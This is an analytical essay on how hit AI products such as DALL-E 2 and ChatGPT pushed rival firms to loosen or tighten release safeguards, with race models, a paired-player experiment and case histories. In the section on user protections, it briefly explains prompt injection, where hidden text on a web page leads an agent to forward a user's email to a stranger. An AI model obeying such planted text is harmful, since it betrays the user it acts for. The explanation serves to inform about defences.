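# How hit AI products change the safety practices of competing firms

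## Safety baselines and how to tell whether a rival's success moves them

Companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) set most of their own release precautions, including how long to test, who gets access, what to block and how much to publish about the dangers. Since 2022 they have made these choices in a market where one product can win more than a million users in months and competitors respond quickly. OpenAI set off the first such rush in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image generator, and a larger one at the end of that year with ChatGPT.

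People often describe these rushes as a race to the bottom, in which each firm drops a safeguard because a rival does without it. But a rival's scandal may also frighten other firms into taking more care, or a firm may copy a competitor's precautions along with its product. Telling these cases apart requires fixed terms and a way to measure caution.

A hit product is an AI product whose use grows so fast that rivals change their plans. A fast follower is a firm that launches a similar product soon after the hit. A wave is the hit and the launches made in response to it. The launch lag is the number of days between the hit's release and a follower's public release.

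The safety baseline is the set of precautions that most firms in a product category take at a given date. One reckless firm does not lower the baseline by itself, although it may account for much of the harm, since users refused by one generator can go to another. A ratchet is a change in the baseline, down or up, that lasts after the pressure that caused it has passed. A rollback is a firm's withdrawal or narrowing of a feature it has already released to the public. Rollbacks work only while the firm runs the system on its own machines, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

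### Five parts that outsiders can observe

No single number captures how careful a firm is, but five parts of its practice leave traces that an outsider can check.

A baseline for pre-release testing includes who examined the system, for how long, and whether any of them came from outside the firm. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI recruited a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that the team included 23 outside researchers.

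Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access to AI systems: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, open to other programs through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. At present the developer picks the level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on release and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead. Leaving the choice to developers also exposes access limits to competition, because a firm that sets its own limit can lift it whenever a rival operates without one.

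What a product refuses depends on both written rules and filters, which do not always agree, so the rules are weak evidence until someone tests the product. In September 2022, OpenAI's rules barred images of celebrities and politicians. Yet Tiku (2022) was able to upload and edit well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, as reported in the Washington Post article *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*.

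Protections for users include age checks, privacy defaults and approvals, which require a system to ask before it sends, buys or deletes something. Approvals matter most when a system acts on a user's behalf, because of prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text the system reads, such as a web page. The model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, so a line hidden on a shopping site can lead it to forward the user's email to a stranger.

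A system card is a published safety document that describes a system's known risks and the developer's measures against them. OpenAI published one for DALL-E 2 and still publishes them for its image generators. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) describes separate checks on the user's request, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

These parts can move in opposite directions. In June 2022, OpenAI loosened one of DALL-E 2's limits and tightened others in a single email. Until then it had let testers generate realistic faces but asked them not to share the results. On 21 June, a date confirmed by a tester's post in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, the company told testers that they could share such faces if the people in them did not exist. In the same email, which Vice saw, it announced that the system would now reject attempts to depict any public figure,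 not only political ones, and would block uploads of human faces. Whether OpenAI became more or less cautious overall depends on how one weighs the sharing of invented faces against the blocking of real people's photographs.

### GPT-2 and staged release in 2019

Staged release means opening a system to growing groups of users while watching for harm. The practice is older than the first wave, and its best-known early case is GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and built it in four sizes, but at first published only the smallest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company did this because larger versions tend to write more reliably, and people might use them to fake news articles, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

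OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with more parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. It released the version with 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Between releases, it watched online forums for plans to misuse the model and worked with four research organisations, which studied, among other things, how convincing readers found the text and how extremists might adapt the model. Anyone could download each version as it came out. Later staged releases have mostly expanded the audience instead of the model's size.

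GPT-2 was a research release rather than a hit product, but several other laboratories responded to it with caution. In August 2019 OpenAI listed three examples. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds language models, had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the large versions of their model Grover. AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and had pointed out that this was no bigger than what was already public. Among the students who replicated GPT-2 independently, one in Munich decided against publishing after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

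Other developers released larger models between August and November. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published the last version, and said "we've continued with our original staged release plan" to give the field one complete example. This is unusually clear evidence about competition, because OpenAI had announced its plan beforehand and did not speed it up when others overtook it. However, the commercial stakes were low, and some observers doubted that there had been much to guard against. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

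### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*), and this time it gave people access in stages. The red team had advised it to begin with trusted users only, and about 400 people, including some OpenAI staff and board members, had access at first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues for such a start because a flaw does less damage among few users, and a developer that hosts the system can repair it or switch it off. The red team also advised OpenAI to remove realistic faces from both generated images and uploads. OpenAI declined, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told Tiku that without the feature the company could not work out how to offer it safely.

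OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2 partly because it feared disinformation, but according to a July report on Michigan Public (2022), company officials also worried that its servers would fail if too many people used the system at once. A waiting list can both guard against misuse and ration scarce machines, and removing it counts as a loss of caution only insofar as it guarded against misuse.

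On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than three million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. On 20 July the company opened a paid beta and started inviting one million people from its waitlist (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have admitted at most 9,000 people in the nine weeks before the beta, so the July invitations enlarged the audience about a hundredfold. OpenAI kept its bans on uploaded faces and on public figures.

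Google and Meta showed that they had systems similar to DALL-E 2 but kept them from the public. Google cited concerns about bias, harassment and misinformation. Midjourney, a competing start-up whose generator runs inside the chat application Discord, opened to everyone in mid-July, according to VentureBeat, roughly 100 days after DALL-E 2 was announced. Its rules were looser, and its head, David Holz, told Tiku that "PG-13 is what we usually tell people". By September it had 40 moderators.

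Stability AI, another start-up, went much further. On 10 August it gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers (Kirn, 2022, *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*). Just over a thousand received the code, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the system had no filter against images of public figures. A few days before the planned public release, someone leaked the weights, the learned parameters that are all a user needs to run the model. Stability AI published them for anyone to download on 22 August. Willison (2022) contrasted this with DALL-E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, writing that "they released the whole thing". The release included a filter, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the settings and that ethical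 and legal use under the licence was "your responsibility". Emad Mostaque, who led the project, told Tiku that restrictions like OpenAI's were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users".

The launch lag between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depends on which date counts as DALL-E 2's release. Stable Diffusion came out 138 days after the April announcement, 33 days after the July beta, and 37 days before DALL-E 2 opened sign-ups to everyone. The first day of outside use is the most workable starting point because every product has one, and it gives a lag of 138 days.

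OpenAI lifted two of its limits on DALL-E 2 in September. Posts collected by Gizmodo show that users were uploading and editing photographs of faces by 19 September, 28 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. The ban on such uploads had lasted 90 days. In a letter to users, partly reproduced in *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022), OpenAI explained that users had missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing family photographs, and that it now had better filters against sexual, political and violent images as well as new ways to detect misuse. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) adds the company's example of a reconstructive surgeon who used the tool to help patients picture results. OpenAI removed the waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. Its explanation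 in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) was similar, that "Learning from real-world use has allowed us to improve our safety systems", and did not mention a competitor.

Set out by the five parts, the changes look like this.

| Part of the baseline | DALL-E 2, 20 July | Stable Diffusion, 22 August | DALL-E 2, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Outside red team, then 105 days of preview | More than 10,000 beta testers; 12 days with researchers | As in July, plus 70 days of beta |
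| Limits on access | Waiting list, one million invitations | None; weights free to download | Sign-up only |
| Refusals | Uploaded faces; public figures; sexual, violent and political images | A filter that users can adjust | As in July, but uploaded faces allowed |
| Protections for users | Reviewers may look at prompts and uploads | Pictures can stay on the user's own computer | As in July |
| Published documents | System card | Model card with limitations | System card |

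The open model arguably protected privacy better than the guarded one, because when a person runs it at home, nobody else sees the pictures. That also means nobody else can step in to stop abuse.

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew count ten precautions around DALL-E 2. They find that these worked well against offensive images, but argue that imitation made them futile in less than five months. They hold OpenAI partly responsible because it proved that such a system was possible and published much of its method. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* partly supports this account, since it credits DALL-E 2 among its sources of insight. But it gives more prominence to the latent diffusion models that Stability AI's own collaborators had already built, so a comparable generator might well have arrived without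 DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues think that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but they object that this one came too soon for regulation and safety work to keep up.

Their account ends before the follower, Stability AI, changed course. On 24 November, 94 days after the public release, the company released a second version, trained without nude images. Users protested. The Decoder reported Mostaque's reply that no critic could explain why a model should contain both sexual material and pictures of children, and that anyone who wanted the former could still add it through further training. Political pressure may also have played a part, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had reported a call for officials to use their powers over such releases, including export controls. The tighter limits lasted. For the year to April 2025, Stability AI described removing harmful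 content from its training data, blocking harmful outputs and enforcing a use policy. So in autumn 2022 the leader loosened its limits while the follower tightened its own. By then, people had already downloaded the August version of Stable Diffusion, and the company could not withdraw it.

### What the dates leave open

OpenAI dropped two limits within 37 days of the launch of a rival product that had neither, and contemporaries inferred that competition was the reason. Tiku wrote that upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example, and VentureBeat mentioned the end of the waiting list alongside the arrival of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Both relied on timing, and several other explanations fit the same dates.

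A firm may relax a rule because experience shows the rule does little good. The documented case is OpenAI's release of the largest GPT-2 model. After nine months OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers in a Cornell survey gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. Holding the largest model back would therefore have had little benefit. OpenAI may have relaxed its rule on faces in DALL-E 2 for the same reason, since the violation figures from May were low.

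Models and filters also improve while a rule is in force, so a feature that was dangerous in April may be tolerable in September. OpenAI gave this explanation itself, but outsiders could not test it because the post that ended the waiting list gave no violation rate to compare with the one from May. The order of events gives the explanation some support. OpenAI had widened access in May and again in July, and had relaxed its rule on sharing faces 62 days before Stable Diffusion's public release, so Stable Diffusion at most sped up a loosening that had already begun.

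A rival's product can change a firm's safety practices without putting commercial pressure on the firm. Once a free model will produce a certain kind of image, DALL-E 2's refusal to produce it protects fewer people, and a firm with no fear of losing customers might drop the rule for that reason alone. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in 2019, arguing that secrecy could no longer stop a determined imitator because the smaller versions were public and the method had been described.

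Firms seldom publish how they reached a decision, and what they do publish can be wrong. OpenAI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions about its policy change on faces. When it ended the DALL-E waiting list, it published a list of milestones that dated the beta to June, but its own announcement of the beta is dated 20 July. Midjourney opened between those dates, so the error makes OpenAI appear to have opened before its competitor rather than just after.

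Scandals also leave more records than precautions do. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, has an entry for DALL-E 2's biased pictures. A filter that works produces no incident to record, and a product that a company withholds, as Google did with its image generators, attracts little coverage. A history based on press reports will therefore tend to show companies becoming less cautious. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 helps correct for this because it covered systems rather than scandals. It found that large companies had, on the whole, become more closed over those years. She thought it was still unclear whether the newer open releases would push them back toward openness.

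Better evidence would have to show what the decision-makers knew and said. It could be an internal memo that weighs a safeguard against a competitor's launch date, or testimony from someone who was present when the decision was made. It could also be a written policy that names competitors, especially one with a competitor clause, which lets a firm relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable system without it. One statement from the 2022 wave comes close. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that some researchers had been keen to get DALL-E 2 out because "they were seeing that others were catching up". But he was describing some colleagues' enthusiasm for the April preview, not the company's reasons for what it did in September.

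A timetable published in advance would also help, because outsiders could see any departure from it. OpenAI published a rough one for GPT-2. For DALL-E 2, Jang wrote in May only that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether opening access on 28 September was early.

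## What models of competition predict, and what experiments found

OpenAI loosened its restrictions on DALL-E 2 in autumn 2022. Several explanations fit this change, and its timing does not show which is right. Formal models make the explanations easier to compare because a modeler has to state what a firm gains by moving early, what it loses if its product fails, and what it knows about its rivals. We can then ask which of these a hit product changes.

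### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work still draws on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

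Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Once µ reaches en, all teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams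 or the enmity between them increases. It rises with µ, because when skill varies widely between teams, lowering safety seldom changes who wins.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble and the strong ones have less need to. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, since otherwise the second team could profitably undercut it. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

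| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble on safety.

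A hit product attracts followers and shows everyone who is ahead, and both increase the danger in most versions of the model. However, the race in the model happens only once, and no customer, court or regulator can punish a careless team. The model also gives no reason to expect a lasting change in safety. Armstrong and colleagues use the word "ratchet" for a sequence in which teams keep answering each other's small cuts in safety. But the safety level depends only on the current number of teams, their enmity, the importance of skill and what they know, so precautions would return if these went back to their earlier values.

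### Why competing firms are sometimes careful

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, think this is most likely because older industries have to bear more of the cost of their failures. They also set out the conditions under which a firm can win customers from a rival by being safer. Buyers must be able to tell how safe a product is, and must prefer the safer one enough to pay for it. The firm must know its own risks and expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

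AI meets these conditions poorly because buyers cannot inspect a neural network, developers struggle to measure its risks, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Courts and regulators can partly compensate for these problems, but in 2019 few rules addressed AI specifically. Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always worth much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its reception, so a follower has less reason to hurry when those advantages are large.

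They express a firm's choice as an inequality. Let p be the probability that a rival takes proper care. Taking care pays if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where a is the firm's payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if it cuts corners while the rival takes care, and d if both cut corners. A collective action problem arises when both firms would prefer a to d but each still expects to do better by cutting corners. A hit product plausibly raises c, since there are more users to capture, and lowers b, since a slow firm has more to lose. A scandal that costs careless firms customers lowers c and d. Trust matters too, and Askell and colleagues cite a promise OpenAI made in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can learn across many domains) before it did.

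Aviation is a useful comparison because passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software any better than users can judge a chatbot. Airlines compete, yet Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* reports that the risk of dying on a US carrier was almost zero over a recent five-year period, and credits shared data and cooperation. Airlines are also regulated. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the US aviation regulator's existing powers let it govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though with gaps in areas such as software assurance and testing.

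So competition does not automatically lead to a race to the bottom. But aviation took more than a century to become safe, and about 185,000 people died in civilian accidents in that time. The makers of image generators and chatbots began without institutions comparable to aviation's. Cooperation among firms may also need an authority to enforce it. Askell and colleagues compare an inspection body run by the US nuclear industry with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. Observers generally rate the nuclear body as more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

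### An illustrative example: how long should a follower test?

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the same firm can become less careful and then more careful again. Suppose a follower has a product ready and must decide how many weeks, t, to test it. Each week of waiting costs L in lost business. A public failure would cost H and has probability p without testing. Testing removes that risk at rate k, so the firm's expected total cost is

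L·t + H·p·exp(−k·t).

Another week is worthwhile if it removes more expected damage than it costs. The two are equal when k·H·p·exp(−k·t) = L, which gives t = (1/k)·ln(kHp/L), or zero if that is negative.

With k = 0.25, p = 0.4, H = $200 million and L = $5 million, the firm's best testing time is about 5.5 weeks, which leaves a 10% chance of failure at release. If a rival then has a hit, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in late 2022, and L rises to $20 million, the best testing time falls to zero and the chance of failure rises to 40%. If a scandal then raises H to $800 million, the best testing time returns to 5.5 weeks, even though L is still $20 million.

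Only the ratio of H to L matters in these three cases. Each doubling of the weekly loss cuts testing by 2.8 weeks, however long the firm tested before, so a firm that tests briefly can easily end up not testing at all. If the hit's effect fades and L returns to $5 million while people still remember the scandal, the firm tests for 11.1 weeks, twice as long as at the start, which would be an upward ratchet. A downward ratchet would require L to stay high, perhaps because each wave brings a new rival, or H to fall, perhaps because customers get used to failures.

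H includes only what the firm itself pays. With the original values, if a failure also did $200 million of damage to other people, 8.3 weeks of testing would minimise the total cost, but the firm would still stop at 5.5 weeks.

### Models from 2026 in which everyone shares the disaster

Three papers from 2026 look at an extreme form of this problem, in which one firm's failure is a catastrophe for every firm. The papers are about the race to AGI or similarly powerful systems, so they apply to consumer products only by analogy.

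*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom on arrival depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Restricting resources could therefore lower that risk in one market and raise it in another.

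Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race numerically. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

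A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces accumulated risk by enough. Under a common rule for all labs, the required reduction equals the discount rate, r, which is 0.25% a month. For a lab racing against others, it is N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π, where N is the number of labs, κ is the prize's sensitivity to arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term reflects that each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the danger it adds. The second is what the lab gains by taking the prize from others. With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month, about 33 times the figure under a common rule.

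| Setting in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

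Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also adjusted κ until three racing labs would choose to spend 50%, so the model is not evidence that real labs race that hard. The finding that the prize matters most is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on the order in which the model is changed. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger its own work adds closes only 39%. The average over both orders is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

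Gan's analysis of safety spending is more relevant to product launches. In the model, if a rule makes every lab raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by putting 75% into capability, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. An industry can therefore do more safety work and also move faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can lower the risk, but they don't reduce what each lab gains by going faster. Restraint by a single lab also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

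In this model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 fell far short of this condition, since it did not oblige other labs to publish and OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose model Gan summarises, study two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. The firms can race forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' race is safest when capabilities are unknown. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. Firms that meet repeatedly can each slow down on condition that the other does, but they need to see what the other is doing.

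### An experiment with paired players

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. These are expert opinions, and there is much less direct evidence of how people behave under such competition.

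*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. They could see each other's previous move, earnings, risk and progress.

A Safe move advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback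 was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, players have a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even in the 90% group. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect 61 units in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. The 60% and 90% groups therefore face a collective action problem of the kind Askell and colleagues describe, whereas in the 10% group both players do slightly better if they always play Unsafe than if they always play Safe.

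The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They had expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also measured each player's willingness to take risks with a separate choice between gambles, and it did not predict Unsafe moves. They added the 10% group after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe 64% of the time, but 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

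Fernández Domingos and Han ran their main regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. In the simplest version that includes earlier moves, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect stayed significant in more detailed versions. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, so part of the apparent response to the opponent in the other regressions may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

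The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the regression (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers warn that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

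The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. At 10% risk, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the favoured strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the experiment best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

All this is weak evidence about how firms behave. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks with a competitor than without one. The players risked a few pounds of their own money and could not harm anyone else, while a company's failure may injure users and bystanders and bring lawsuits or new rules. Each player also had two minutes to decide alone, whereas a company's decisions involve managers, lawyers and engineers who disagree.

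The setback rule is also a problem, because a player who lost the race faced no risk. Players who seemed likely to lose therefore had less reason to avoid unsafe moves, which may partly explain why players took more risks when they were behind. By contrast, a company that releases a faulty chatbot can suffer a scandal whether or not it leads the market. A closer test would have some players develop alone and make losers as well as winners bear the consequences of a failure.

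## ChatGPT and the chatbots rushed out after it, 2022 to 2024

In autumn 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that most people could not use. Google had announced one called Meena in 2020. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report carried by Communications Today, cites three people who said Google judged Meena too risky to release. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and from August 2022 it let consumers try a limited version in its AI Test Kitchen app. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people producing material "en masse without any controls". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive such a change, as O'Brien reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*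 (2023).

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer were harmful or plagiarised. Current and former employees described both concerns to the Washington Post in a January 2023 report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

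Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, but it attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". If a user asked about religion, for instance, BlenderBot changed the subject. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics found its answers inaccurate and sometimes biased.

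In March 2023 Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees, wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. It said it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It was now offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Google's LaMDA was probably not much weaker than OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* compared the two in early 2023 with the help of a Google engineer. LaMDA got five of ten competition maths problems right to ChatGPT's three, and seven of ten reading questions to ChatGPT's nine. Twenty questions are too few to rank the systems, and they didn't test how either behaves with a hostile user. But the results suggest that Google held LaMDA back for reasons other than a lack of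 ability.

### ChatGPT and its followers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Unlike DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released in stages earlier that year, ChatGPT had no waiting list. OpenAI also published no system card for it. OpenAI's business customers already widely used the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which may be why the company saw little need to publish a new round of tests. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million monthly users by early 2023.

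Four chatbots from other companies reached the public within four months. The table shows when ordinary customers could first get access, even if they had to apply or pay.

| Chatbot | Release | Launch lag | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | 69 days | People admitted from a waiting list |
| My AI (Snap) | 27 February 2023 | 89 days | Paying Snapchat subscribers |
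| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023 | 104 days | Mainly businesses that applied |
| Bard (Google) | 21 March 2023 | 111 days | Some adults in the US and UK |

Google had announced Bard on 6 February and given it first to "trusted testers", as Bove reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023). Even after the March release, Google admitted only some users aged 18 and over, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot*. All four followers therefore started with tighter access limits than ChatGPT. Snap soon dropped its limits, opening My AI to all its users on 19 April, 140 days after ChatGPT's release.

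The launch lags are a poor measure of how long the companies had been preparing. Around May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, Microsoft employees warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saw OpenAI's newest model that summer and pushed every product team to adopt AI. Microsoft therefore did not conceive Bing Chat as a response to ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's success may well have affected how and when Microsoft released it.

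### Google's "code red"

The evidence that OpenAI relaxed its rules on DALL-E 2 because of competition is mostly timing, but for Google's response to ChatGPT there are also internal documents. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google slide presentation (Deccan Herald also carried the report). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

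The presentation also set out changes to how Google checked its products. A fast track called the "Green Lane" would push the staff who reviewed technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. Teams that built AI would find ways to do their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google's priorities for the planned search chatbot were accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

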